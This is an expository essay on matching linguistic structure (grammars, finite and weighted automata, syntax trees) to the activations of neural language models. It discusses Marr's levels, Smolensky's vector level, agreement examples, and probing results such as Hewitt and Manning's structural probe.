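# Matching neural network internals to linguistic structure, and the case for a level in between

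## Vectors, grammars and machines with states

A linguist describes a sentence using words, categories such as "noun phrase", and rules for combining them. A neural network, the kind of program behind present-day chatbots, represents the same sentence as lists of numbers and computes further lists from them. The mapping problem is to state and test a correspondence between the units of linguistic theory and the units of a neural system, biological or artificial. The name comes from neuroscience. *Automata in Space* (Llarena, 2024) takes it from David Poeppel and describes the task as aligning things like morphemes and phrases with things like neurons, cortical columns and oscillations. Artificial networks raise the same difficulty, although researchers can read and alter every number inside them.

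### A tree and a list of numbers

In 1956 the linguist Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, gave a grammar small enough to print whole:

```
Sentence → NP VP
VP       → Verb NP
NP       → the man, the book
Verb     → took
```

Each arrow means "rewrite the left side as the right side"; NP stands for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Starting from "Sentence" and rewriting until only words remain, one can produce "the man took the book". A tree records which rule produced which part:

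```
          Sentence
         /        \
       NP          VP
       |          /  \
    the man    Verb   NP
                |      |
              took   the book
```

The tree shows how the words are grouped as well as their order. It groups "took" with "the book" and leaves "the man" outside, which is why "took the book" can answer "What did he do?" but "man took the" can't answer any question.

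The simplest way to represent "the man took the book" as numbers is to give each word a vector, meaning a list of numbers of fixed length, and add the vectors up. Suppose a toy network uses two numbers per word: [0.1, 0.4] for "the", [1.2, −0.5] for "man", [−0.7, 0.9] for "took" and [0.9, 0.2] for "book". The five words then add up to [1.6, 1.4]. Nobody could recover the sentence's syntax tree by looking at that pair of numbers. "The book took the man" also adds up to the same pair, a defect of plain addition that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. A network that tells the two sentences apart must have some better way of recording who did what. The vector that McCoy and colleagues print beside a syntax tree of the same sentence has about fifty entries and begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763. The vectors they analyse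 mostly have hundreds or thousands of entries.

Length is only part of the problem, and McCoy and colleagues illustrate the rest with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA can be written as [3, 1], which is easy to read. Stretching, rotating and shifting the space, for instance by replacing each pair [x, y] with [0.5x + 2y − 1, −x + 0.3y + 0.4], turns CA into [2.5, −2.3], which looks arbitrary to a reader who does not know the formula. Yet the pairs of letters still form a regular, though slanted, grid, and a network can undo the change with one multiplication and one addition. A vector's appearance is therefore poor evidence of whether it has an orderly structure.

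Going from the tree to the numbers is no easier. Chomsky's rules determine which strings are sentences and how their parts group, but not what numbers should represent a noun phrase. Two networks trained from different random starting points will usually represent the same sentence with different numbers, even when they behave alike.

### What a network holds while it reads

Two designs matter for what follows. The older one is the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a single vector that it updates at every word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the update as

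hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for the current word and hₜ₋₁ is the vector left over from the previous step. U and W are matrices (grids of numbers), and g is a fixed nonlinear function, which lets the network compute more than weighted sums. The vector h, called the hidden state, starts at zero. In "the man took the book" the network updates it five times, once per word, and after "book" h₅ holds everything the network has kept of the sentence. The design doesn't limit how far back the information in h can reach, and Jurafsky and Martin note that in principle it can include the first word.

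The matrices U and W are weights. Training adjusts them, typically by having the network repeatedly predict the next word and correcting its errors, and afterwards they stay the same for every sentence. The hidden state changes with each sentence and each word. Temporary values like these are called "activations", and "activation vector" and "hidden state" both refer to the list of numbers a network holds at one point in its processing.

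The newer design is the transformer, which *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention can copy information from one token's vector into another's, and then another operation works on each vector separately. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) picture this as one stream per token, with attention moving information between streams. When the model reads from left to right, the stream for "took" can use information from "the man" but not from "the book".

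A recurrent network produces one vector per word, each computed from the previous one. A twelve-layer transformer given five tokens produces sixty vectors, one for each token at each layer, and no single vector has to summarise the sentence so far. This makes it less obvious where to look in a transformer for anything like a "state".

### Machines with states

An automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between states by fixed rules. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, defines a finite automaton by five parts: a set of symbols, a finite set of states, a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The machine accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. The set of all strings it accepts is its language in the mathematical sense.

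The parity machine is about the smallest useful state machine. It reads 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It starts in "even", and "odd" is its only accepting state.

| Current state | Next state after reading 0 | Next state after reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

When the machine reads the string 1101, the first 1 moves it from even to odd, and the second moves it back to even. The 0 changes nothing. The last 1 moves it to odd, where it stops, so it accepts the string, which contains three 1s.

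What the machine has forgotten is as important as what it has kept. After 1101 it stands in the same state as after a single 1, or after 0001000, and it will treat whatever follows in the same way in all three cases. A state is in effect a class of pasts that no longer need telling apart. The recurrent network also carries one thing forward and updates it at each symbol, but its hidden state can take any of a vast number of values where the parity machine has two. Whether those values fall into two groups that behave like "even" and "odd" is something one has to test. (Llarena also writes the parity machine itself as vectors and matrices, a form that makes the comparison much closer.)

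A grammar can describe the same language. Llarena lists its rules beside the table: S may become 0S or 1T, and T may become 0T or 1S or may end the string. S and T correspond to the states "even" and "odd". Stephen Kleene proved that a similar translation exists between finite automata and regular expressions, the search patterns familiar to programmers. According to Merrill, this theory grew out of the study of neural circuits. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of artificial neurons in 1943 that resembled a finite automaton, and Kleene and Marvin Minsky then developed the mathematics.

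No finite automaton can accept exactly the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, written aⁿbⁿ). A machine with ten states, for example, has fewer states than the eleven possible inputs of zero to ten a's, so at least two of these inputs, say three a's and seven a's, must leave it in the same state. From then on it processes both in the same way, so if it accepts aaabbb, it must also wrongly accept seven a's followed by three b's. A machine with more states can handle longer strings, but the same argument applies to any finite number of states.

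Chomsky used this kind of argument against finite-state grammars of English. "If" calls for "then" and "either" calls for "or", and a sentence can nest one pair inside another. He showed that a finite-state grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states to handle a sentence with m such dependencies. English sets no fixed limit on m, so no finite number of states is enough. Nobody utters sentences nested forty deep, and Chomsky granted that a finite-state grammar is possible if depth is limited, since even a list of sentences would count as one. But he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be of much use or interest. Computers and brains are also finite, so they too could be described as finite-state machines, but by the same argument the description would be too complex to be of much use.

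Extra memory removes the limit. A counter is a whole number that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero, so it can count up on each a, count down on each b, and check for zero at the end. A stack is a pile of symbols. The machine can add a symbol to the top or remove the top one, so it can store the order of the symbols as well as their number.

Chomsky arranged languages in a hierarchy according to the rules needed to produce them, and each class has a matching machine. The three lower classes are these:

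| Class of language | Example pattern | Some strings | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | ab* (one a, then any number of b's) | a, ab, abb | finite automaton |
| Context-free | aⁿbⁿ | ab, aabb | automaton with a stack, free to try several moves |
| Context-sensitive | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | abc, aabbcc | machine with general memory in proportion to the length of the input |

Every regular language is context-free, and every context-free language is context-sensitive, leaving aside a technicality about the empty string. Parts of English are regular. *One model for the learning of language* gives the example of adjectives, which can pile up before a noun without anyone having to count them. Counters do not fit neatly into the table. Merrill shows that two counters are enough to recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which a single stack cannot do because matching the a's with the b's empties it before the c's arrive. However,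 a stack can check that two kinds of bracket close in the right order, and counters cannot. Many linguists place human languages slightly above the context-free class. The standard evidence comes from Swiss German, where a series of nouns can pair with a series of verbs in the same order, the first noun with the first verb and so on, so that the pairs cross where in English they would nest.

### Levels of description

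The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the usual reason for thinking that trees, automata and activations need not be rival accounts of a sentence. One can ask what any information-processing system computes, what procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out that procedure. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) listed four levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the algorithm as committed to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. Marr later reduced the list to three.

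The parity task shows why the levels are distinct. The system computes whether a string has an odd number of 1s. One procedure switches between two states at every 1. Another counts all the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is divisible by two. Both give the same answer on every string, so we can't tell from the answers alone which procedure a system follows. Either procedure could be carried out on a silicon chip or with pencil and paper.

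In this scheme, a grammar belongs at the top because it specifies which strings are sentences and what structure they have. It doesn't specify the order of work. Chomsky, for example, derives "the man took the book" in two ways, expanding the verb phrase either before or after filling in the subject, and counts the two derivations as equivalent because they yield the same tree. An automaton belongs in the middle because it specifies what happens at each symbol. Activations and weights belong at the bottom. Llarena keeps the older list of four levels because the extra one covers the step between procedure and material, where points in the space of hidden states stand for the automaton's states and moves between those points stand for its transitions.

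This assignment of formalisms to levels is rough. For parity, the grammar and the automaton are nearly the same, and either can describe what to compute or how to compute it. They differ more when structures are nested, because a tree for a whole sentence then leaves much unspecified about what a reader or a network must remember halfway through. Some researchers use "intermediate level" to mean a description more abstract than activations and weights but more procedural than a grammar. Candidates include an automaton and a scheme that pairs each word with its position in the sentence and stores the pairs in a vector, as tensor product representations do.

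Researchers have two main tools for checking such a description against a real network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a label, such as part of speech, from the network's activations. An intervention changes activations during processing to test whether the network's behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. According to seminar slides from Imperial College London (2026), probing is a way of observing correlations, and a mechanistic explanation must also predict the effects of interventions.

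Is a level between grammar and activations needed, or can one match noun phrases and rules to vectors directly? And when a symbolic description fits a network, did the researcher find it there or impose it? For example, suppose a recurrent network solves parity by passing through thousands of different hidden states. Before saying that the network carries out the two-state machine, the researcher has to decide which of those vectors count as "even" and which as "odd". With enough freedom in that decision, almost any network could be made to fit.

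## The argument that a direct match skips a level

The case for an intermediate level comes from research on the brain. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The units of linguistics and the units of a neural system differ in grain and in kind.
2. Finding out where a neural system deals with some part of language does not tell us how it does so.
3. An explanation must therefore state what the neural units compute, and how that computation yields the linguistic facts.
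4. Neither list of units supplies the vocabulary for such a statement, so it has to come from a level in between.

Most of the disagreement is over the last step.

### From brains to trained networks

In 2005 Poeppel and the linguist David Embick compared the basic elements of linguistics with those of neuroscience and named two obstacles to matching them. One, the "granularity mismatch problem" (their wording, as quoted in a letter in Inference), is that linguists work with fine distinctions and explicit operations, while neuroscientists of language work with broader ones. A syntactician separates agreement from case marking, and both from the rules that tie a pronoun to its antecedent. Researchers running a brain-imaging study may treat all of these as one thing, "syntax", and look for the patch of cortex that responds to it. The usual candidate is Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe,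 which also responds to many tasks that don't involve syntax. Poeppel and Embick did not find this surprising, since if the area carries out some small operation that syntax shares with other abilities, it should respond to all of them.

The "ontological incommensurability problem" would remain even if both lists were equally fine-grained. A noun phrase is made of words and smaller phrases, and a cortical column is made of cells. No item on either list is identical to, or made up of, items on the other. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, regard the mismatch of grain as a practical constraint and the difference in kind as one of principle. Better instruments and better-designed experiments may fix the mismatch of grain, but they can't remove the difference in kind.

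Poeppel (2012), in *The maps problem and the mapping problem*, separates the mapping problem from the maps problem, which is the question of which regions underpin phonology, syntax or semantics. Even if a scanner could locate subject-verb agreement to within a cubic millimetre, we would still not know how the tissue there gets from a plural subject to a plural verb. To explain that, Poeppel asks for computationally explicit linking hypotheses "at the right level of abstraction". One suggestion is to look for them in small circuits, because we can describe the same circuit both by what it does, such as adding two quantities, and by how its parts connect.

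Hale et al. (2021) review a related approach that uses computational models of language processing to specify how properties of a language might affect neural signals from moment to moment. They also report that the field has not agreed on which linguistic elements to connect to those signals. Candidates include the noun phrase, particular constructions, and something more general like Merge, the operation of combining two items into one that many syntacticians take as basic.

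Researchers can examine an artificial network in as much detail as they need. The mismatch of grain is reversed, since the network's parts are much finer than the linguist's, but the two sets of parts still differ in kind. That difference became a practical matter in 2019, when the linguist Joe Pater published an article in the journal *Language* calling for what Linzen (2019), in a reply, describes as greater fusion between linguistics and research on neural networks. Pater proposed, among other things, using networks to model how a learner acquires a grammar within an existing grammatical theory.

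Dunbar (2019), in *Generative Grammar, Neural Networks, and the Implementational Mapping Problem*, objected that this is hard to do. Suppose we train a network on the sentences a child hears, to find out whether a learner could acquire trees of a certain sort from them. Even if the network does well on new sentences, we see only a sequence of numbers, and we can't tell whether those numbers are an instance of a tree. Dunbar lists several things the network may have learned. It may have arrived at a grammar that the theory allows, perhaps in an unfamiliar notation, or at an approximation to one. It may instead have found a solution that the theory allows but nobody foresaw, or one that the theory rules out. Feedforward networks can in principle approximate any function as closely as one likes, so some network could implement any given grammar. But because this is true of every grammar, it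 doesn't help us determine which one, if any, a particular network has learned.

In *Some thoughts on Pearl 2019 + Dunbar 2019*, Pearl (2019) treats Dunbar's problem as basically the problem of interpretability, and holds that networks can advance linguistic theory only if we solve it. Pearl thinks that if we can read what a network has built, we may find that it combined the familiar pieces into things linguists had not thought of.

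Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, also replying to Pater, wanted formal language theory to play a larger role. Pater had suggested that modern networks threaten the argument for a rich innate grammar, because they seem to learn so much without one. Rawski and Heinz answered that every learner has biases, and that a network may have biases we don't know about. Formal language theory offers a way to describe these biases, since it classifies patterns by the machines needed to recognise them, whatever those machines are made of. Researchers can test whether a network learns aⁿbⁿ, and whether it extends the pattern as a counter would or only as far as a fixed number of states allows, without first working out what any of its internal values represent.

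None of this yet amounts to step 4. Dunbar wants a way to construct and evaluate a mapping between a grammar and a network, but does not claim that the mapping must pass through an intermediate level. Dunbar's reading of Marr's levels also makes a missing level harder to find. Dunbar takes generative grammar to cover two of them already: what the system computes, and how it encodes and manipulates information. That leaves a gap only between the algorithm and the hardware. Anyone who thinks a grammar specifies only sentences and their structures, not the order of the steps that produce them, will find the second of these levels missing.

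### Two candidates for the middle

*Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) distinguishes symbolic, vectorial and neural levels of description and calls the vectorial level an "interlingua" between the other two. The symbolic level contains structures such as trees. A fixed mapping sends each tree to a point in a vector space, with similar trees sent to nearby points. At the neural level, one chooses axes for the space, so that each point becomes a list of activations, one per abstract neuron. The vectorial level is separate because the same points have different lists of activations when the axes change. In the previous section, the pairs of letters kept their grid when their numbers changed, so the grid is a fact about the vectorial level and the particular numbers are facts about the neural level.

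Smolensky proves that the basic operations on trees with two branches, taking out a branch and building a tree from two branches, become linear transformations of the vectors, that is, multiplications by a matrix. Consider a function that swaps the branches of a tree. Let s be the vector for the tree, let L and R be the matrices that extract its left and right branches, and let P and Q be the matrices that put a branch in left and right position. The vector for the swapped tree is then

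P R s + Q L s = (P R + Q L) s = W s

A symbolic program would take the tree apart, store the two pieces and put them back the other way round. The network just multiplies its input once by the matrix W, whose entries are its weights. It never holds the left branch on its own between input and output. Smolensky concludes that, for functions like this, a symbolic description can correctly state what the network computes, but no algorithm over symbols describes how it gets from input to output.

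Llarena wants almost the reverse. On this view, the best causal explanation of neural computation is a series of steps that solve the task, or fail to, and the steps should come from a well-understood machine. The machine Llarena chooses is the weighted automaton, an automaton written as vectors and matrices, so that reading a symbol multiplies the state vector by that symbol's matrix. Llarena intends it as a reference model for all distributed representations of linguistic abilities, whatever the architecture of the network. So far the work covers only tasks that come down to regular languages, such as parity, and Llarena hopes to reach context-free languages by adding a stack. (The experiments themselves, on small trained networks, come later.)

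Both proposals put vectors at the intermediate level, but they differ on what happens there. If Smolensky is right, a search for symbolic steps between input and output will find none for at least some functions, even in a network that handles trees perfectly.

### The keys to the cabinet

A constructed example shows what an automaton adds to a grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the singular noun "cabinet" stands right next to it. A small grammar can express this:

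```
Sentence → NP[n] Verb[n]
NP[n]    → the Noun[n]
NP[n]    → the Noun[n] to NP[m]
```

Here n and m each stand for singular or plural, and n must have the same value throughout a rule. In the last rule, m is the number of "cabinet". Since m doesn't appear to the left of the arrow, it cannot affect the verb.

Now take a machine that reads from left to right:

| Current state | the, to | key, cabinet | keys, cabinets | is | are |
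|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | singular | plural | reject | reject |
| singular | singular | singular | singular | accept | reject |
| plural | plural | plural | plural | reject | accept |

"The" leaves the machine in "start", and "keys" moves it to "plural". The words "to", "the" and "cabinet" leave it there, and "are" leads it to accept. The machine checks only number, so it would also accept "the keys cabinet to are", which the grammar excludes.

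Written as a weighted automaton, the machine looks more like something a network might hold. Let [1, 0, 0] stand for "start", [0, 1, 0] for "singular" and [0, 0, 1] for "plural". Each word before the verb has a matrix whose rows give the next state from each of the three:

```
the, to:  [1 0 0]     keys:  [0 0 1]     cabinet:  [0 1 0]
          [0 1 0]            [0 1 0]               [0 1 0]
          [0 0 1]            [0 0 1]               [0 0 1]
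```

Multiplying [1, 0, 0] by the matrices for "the", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet" in turn gives [0, 0, 1]. The middle entry is the score for "is" and the last is the score for "are". As with Smolensky's points, one can choose other axes. For any invertible matrix R, replacing every state vector v with vR and every word matrix M with R⁻¹MR (and adjusting the scores to match) yields a machine that gives the same answers, though its numbers can look like noise.

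No one expects a trained network to contain these matrices as such, because its update includes a nonlinear function and its hidden state has to track much besides number. But the machine does imply predictions about a recurrent network's vectors. The vectors after "the keys", "the keys to" and "the keys to the cabinet" should lie in one region of the space, and those after "the key" and "the key to the cabinets" in another. Reading "cabinet" or "cabinets" should move the vector within its region but never into the other. From anywhere in the plural region, the network should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher replaces the vector after "the keys" with the vector after "the key" and then has the network read "to the cabinet", it should give "is" the higher probability.

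None of these predictions about timing follow from the grammar alone. A different machine could store the number of both the first noun and the latest one, but use only the first when the verb arrives. It would give the same answers as the machine in the table, but it would be in different states after "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets". The grammar fits both machines equally well. (Both can also be true of the same network, since ignoring the larger machine's extra memory turns it into the smaller one.) A machine that stored only the latest noun's number would also behave differently, getting "the keys are" right but "the keys to the cabinet are" wrong.

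The machine in the table needs no extra states for further modifiers. In "the keys to the cabinets to the room are", it stays in "plural". Clauses in the middle of the sentence do require more states. In "the keys that the man holds are", a machine that has reached "man" must store that "keys" still needs a plural verb and that "man" needs a singular one first. Two pending subjects allow four combinations of singular and plural, so the machine needs four states at that point. "The keys that the man that the girls know holds are" has three pending subjects after "girls", so it needs eight. Chomsky's 2ᵐ argument about nested dependencies applies here too, so ten pending subjects would require 1,024 states. A stack again solves the problem, by holding the number of each subject until its verb comes.

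A network could also represent the pending subjects in a vector space, with a separate direction for each. A point lies on either the singular or the plural side along each direction, so ten directions are enough for all 1,024 combinations. A flat list of 1,024 states would still describe such a network correctly, but it wouldn't show that the states are built from ten independent choices. A better description, of the sort McCoy and colleagues test on real networks, would specify which value fills which position, such as plural for the outermost subject and singular for the next. So even if some intermediate level is needed, the example doesn't show that it has to be an automaton.

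Transformers raise a different difficulty. When a transformer predicts the word after "cabinet", attention can still get the grammatical number of "keys" directly from the vector for that word. The network doesn't have to carry "plural" through "to the cabinet". A researcher who looked for the plural region at each of those words might find none, even if the network always got agreement right.

### Four views of the symbols

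Whether a symbolic machine of any kind is worth looking for depends on what one thinks symbols are doing in a theory of language.

On the eliminative view, linguistic rules can be discarded. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. They point to hand-written systems such as SHRDLU, which followed instructions about a small world of blocks but used methods that failed outside narrow domains. Large language models succeeded where those systems failed, by statistical learning in a single high-dimensional space. Nastase and colleagues also argue that rules impose a boundary that the network doesn't have. English speakers say "he made her sad" and "he drove her crazy", but not "he drove her sad". A linguist may look for a rule to explain the contrast, whereas the network learns the whole distribution of attested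 patterns and treats regular and irregular forms in fundamentally the same way. Similarly, some of the linguists whom Mansfield and Wilcox (2024) survey in *Looking forward* would treat the language model itself as the theory, just as a theory of hurricanes may include a statistical model of the weather.

Nastase and colleagues use agreement with a distant subject as an example of a dependency that a network can exploit without representing it "in an easily interpretable form". This is surely right, but the network must still represent the subject's number in some form. When a recurrent network reaches the verb, its hidden state is its only record of the earlier words, so if it chooses the correct verb form after both "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinet", the vectors after those phrases must differ. We don't know in advance whether they differ in the same way as the vectors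 for "the dogs near the tree" and "the dog near the tree". If the difference took an unrelated form for each noun, "plural" would be a label for many unrelated differences, and the eliminativist would have a good case. But if one direction separated plural from singular for all nouns, a description that dropped the word "plural" would leave out something true about the network.

The implementational view goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) restates their argument with the sentence "dogs chase cats". Anyone who understands it can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system guarantees this because it applies the same rule to whatever fills the two positions, but a traditional neural network doesn't. On the implementational view, a network that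 does this reliably must contain a symbol system, and its activations are to that system what voltages are to a computer program. Berent and Marcus, in *No Integration without Structured Representations*, made a similar demand of Pater, whose conciliatory tone they thought hid a real disagreement.

The weak part of the argument is its claim that systematic thought must involve symbols. Griffiths and colleagues report that language models now do a good deal of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only symbol systems could do. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and its novel sentences were mostly grammatical. Either such networks have come to implement symbols or symbols were never required, and the models' success alone doesn't show which. People are also less systematic than the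 argument assumes. World knowledge interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is logically valid.

On the limitivist view, symbolic rules approximate what a network does, much as Newton's laws approximate the behaviour of large, slow objects without being fundamental laws. Smolensky's position is close to this, although it allows a network to compute some symbolic functions exactly. The main attraction of the view is that it can account for mistakes. People sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are", which the machine in the table would never do. A network in which the number of the nearer noun slightly influences the choice of verb would occasionally make such mistakes, and would make them more often when the two nouns differ in number. However, a point halfway between two trees does not represent a sentence, so something must return the activations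 to a state that represents a definite structure. Smolensky adds a separate process to do this.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that a symbolic system may describe the problem a mind or network has to solve rather than the procedure that solves it. Their evidence is that networks show symbol-like abilities after training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as computer code, mathematics and natural language. On this view, the grammar of agreement would explain why "are" is the right answer, but it would be a mistake to look for the grammar's rules among the activations. Nastase and colleagues would reject natural language as an example, since they deny that a system of rules over discrete symbols underlies it.

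Griffiths and colleagues also warn that choosing a formalism does not commit anyone to a level. Logic can describe the solution to a problem or serve as a hypothesis about how people reason, and the same goes for automata. The table above might only state compactly which verbs are correct. It becomes a claim about a procedure only when someone says that the network passes through its states in order and that changing a state changes what follows. If Griffiths and colleagues are right, there is a procedure in the middle, but it is most naturally described using vectors and weighted sums, and an automaton would at best summarise its results. They think the truth probably lies somewhere between implementation and elimination, and that finding out where will take a clearer account of when one system counts as implementing another.

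### What matching behaviour licenses

In 2026, linguists and psychologists debated in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* how much one can infer about procedure from the fact that language models use language so well. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argued that such models tell us something about human language but don't replace linguistic theory. About 25 commentaries followed. Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), responds to the complaint of Philip Resnik, and of Nair and Phillips, that a match with human behaviour belongs to Marr's top level and does not by itself justify conclusions about the algorithm or the hardware.

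Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and who let us examine their brains. He asked why anyone would expect to find the mechanisms of the human mind there. He compared sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, with dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could inspect, because they would have to ask which features of their own method are necessary for finding prey. Futrell and Mahowald also expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because of the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so systems that succeed at them should resemble one another.

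Another commentary, *A promise of LLMs*, accepts the principle but questions its application. Large models learn from about 30 trillion words and people from roughly 100 million, a gap so large that they may not be solving the same problem. The commentary also relies on a proof that transformers cannot represent the context-free grammars that linguists usually use. If so, someone has to explain how softer constraints produce something equivalent to hierarchy, and determine whether linguists need a new theory of hierarchy.

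The critics are right that testing which verb a system prefers cannot separate the two machines for "the keys to the cabinet", because both give identical answers. Futrell and Mahowald grant that researchers must state which level they are aiming at and what evidence would bear on it. But behaviour can still rule out the machine that remembers only the latest noun, provided that the test includes sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. Futrell and Mahowald cite a case in which such a test mattered. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues showed that a different training objective, on the same data, led networks to the rule based on hierarchical structure.

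Futrell and Mahowald also offer a way to keep grammar without matching it to a mechanism. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, a regularity that supports predictions even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese. They probably had not stored that sentence in their heads before someone asked, but the belief still helps predict what they will say. Noun phrases may be real patterns in the same sense. If so, linguists who study only which sentences people accept have not skipped a level, because their theory never depended on a link to neurons or activations. The argument for an intermediate level applies to those who want to know how the pattern comes about.

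### Must there be a middle level?

Steps 1 to 3 of the argument establish that someone has to write down an explicit link between the linguistic units and the neural ones. Step 4 adds that the link must pass through an intermediate level, which doesn't follow. Smolensky's mapping from trees to vectors is an explicit link that uses no automaton. In the agreement example, one could take the value "plural" directly from the grammar and look for a corresponding region of vector space. Such a direct match can succeed, but it leaves out when the value is settled, what information the network can safely discard, and what happens to the value as more words come in.

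Poeppel and Adolfi offer a precedent that is awkward for this argument. They compare the mapping problem to the relation between chemistry and physics around 1900, when the units of the two sciences did not match. As they tell it, physics changed its basic commitments until the two could be joined, without reducing chemistry to physics or adding a third science between them. Linguists or interpretability researchers might likewise need to revise their lists of units, after which a direct match might look natural.

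The argument also risks a regress. If two levels that differ in kind can be connected only through a third, then the third presumably differs in kind from both and needs further levels to connect it to each. The regress stops only if the middle level has something in common with both of the others. This is a good argument for weighted automata and Smolensky's vector spaces in particular. A weighted automaton has states and transitions, which connect it to symbolic descriptions of a language, and its states are vectors, which can be compared with a network's. An ordinary state table also connects to symbolic descriptions, but it has no vectors to compare with the network's.

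The fact that a network works step by step does not show that a middle level exists, except in the trivial sense that the network's own update equation correctly describes those steps. The argument needs a description that is much shorter than the list of weights and still tracks what the network does, and no argument from a list of parts can guarantee that there is one. Futrell and Mahowald quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as doubting it, on the grounds that if simple rules explained why a network recognises a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. Hinton was talking about vision, but networks that handle language could be in the same position. The opposite danger, already seen with the parity machine, is that such descriptions are too easy to find. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that one can describe almost any object as carrying out any finite automaton.

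"Necessary" is therefore too strong, unless one defines "explanation" to require a procedure, as Llarena comes close to doing. But a grammar is compatible with many procedures, so anyone who wants to predict what a network's activations will do between "keys" and "are" has to add something to the grammar. An intermediate description is a disciplined way to do this because it commits the researcher to particular regions, transitions and effects of tampering with them, any of which may turn out to be wrong.

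## Reading linguistic categories off a model's activations

The most direct way to match a grammar with a network is to try to predict a linguistic category, such as "noun" or "verb", from the network's activations. A probe does this without an automaton or other intermediate description.

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, runs them through a trained network and saves each word's vector at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on these vectors and labels, leaving the network's weights fixed, and tests it on sentences kept out of training. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one list of weights per label. It multiplies each list by the word's vector entry by entry, adds up the products, and picks the label with the highest total. In the toy example from the start, the vector for "book" is [0.9, 0.2]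 and the vector for "took" is [−0.7, 0.9]. If training produces the weights [2, 1] for "noun" and [−1, 2] for "verb", "book" scores 2.0 as a noun and −0.5 as a verb, while "took" scores −0.5 and 2.5, so the probe labels both correctly.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, and it assigned the correct one of 45 part-of-speech tags to 97.2 per cent of words. The same kind of probe still scored 96.3 per cent when they instead ran ELMo's vectors for single words through a recurrent layer with random weights. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe can get most tags right just by identifying the word.

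### A tree as a set of distances

Parts of speech belong to single words, whereas a tree relates all the words of a sentence to one another. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees. They used dependency trees, which have no phrases and link each word directly to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb:

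```
dogs — chase — cats
```

The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them: one from "dogs" to "chase", one from "chase" to "cats", and two from "dogs" to "cats". Anyone who has all the distances can redraw the tree by linking the pairs at distance one. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, turns word vectors into points whose squared distances match these counts. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the squared distance is

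d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

That is, one subtracts the vectors, multiplies the difference by B, squares each entry of the result and adds up the squares.

Suppose that a toy network gives "dogs" the vector [2, 1, 5], "chase" [1, 1, −4] and "cats" [1, 2, 6], and that B is

```
[1 0 0]
[0 1 0]
```

This B keeps the first two entries and drops the third, so the words become the points [2, 1], [1, 1] and [1, 2]. A trained B would normally mix the entries.

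| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance without B | Squared distance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 82 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One can build a minimum spanning tree from the distances by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest pair that isn't already connected, and so on until every word is attached. Without B, this procedure links "dogs" to "cats" and then "dogs" to "chase", so only one of the two links is correct, whereas both are correct with B. The usual score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction and type.

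The square matters because ordinary distances cannot fit most trees. If a verb has three dependents, each pair of them should be two units apart with the verb halfway between, which is impossible for three different points. With squared distances, each link can be one unit long and at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning, though, chose the square because it worked better in practice. They trained B by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the gap between squared distance and tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a collection of annotated sentences.

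| What the tree comes from | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's vectors for single words | 26.8 |
| Linking each word to the next, with no network | 48.9 |
| Recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
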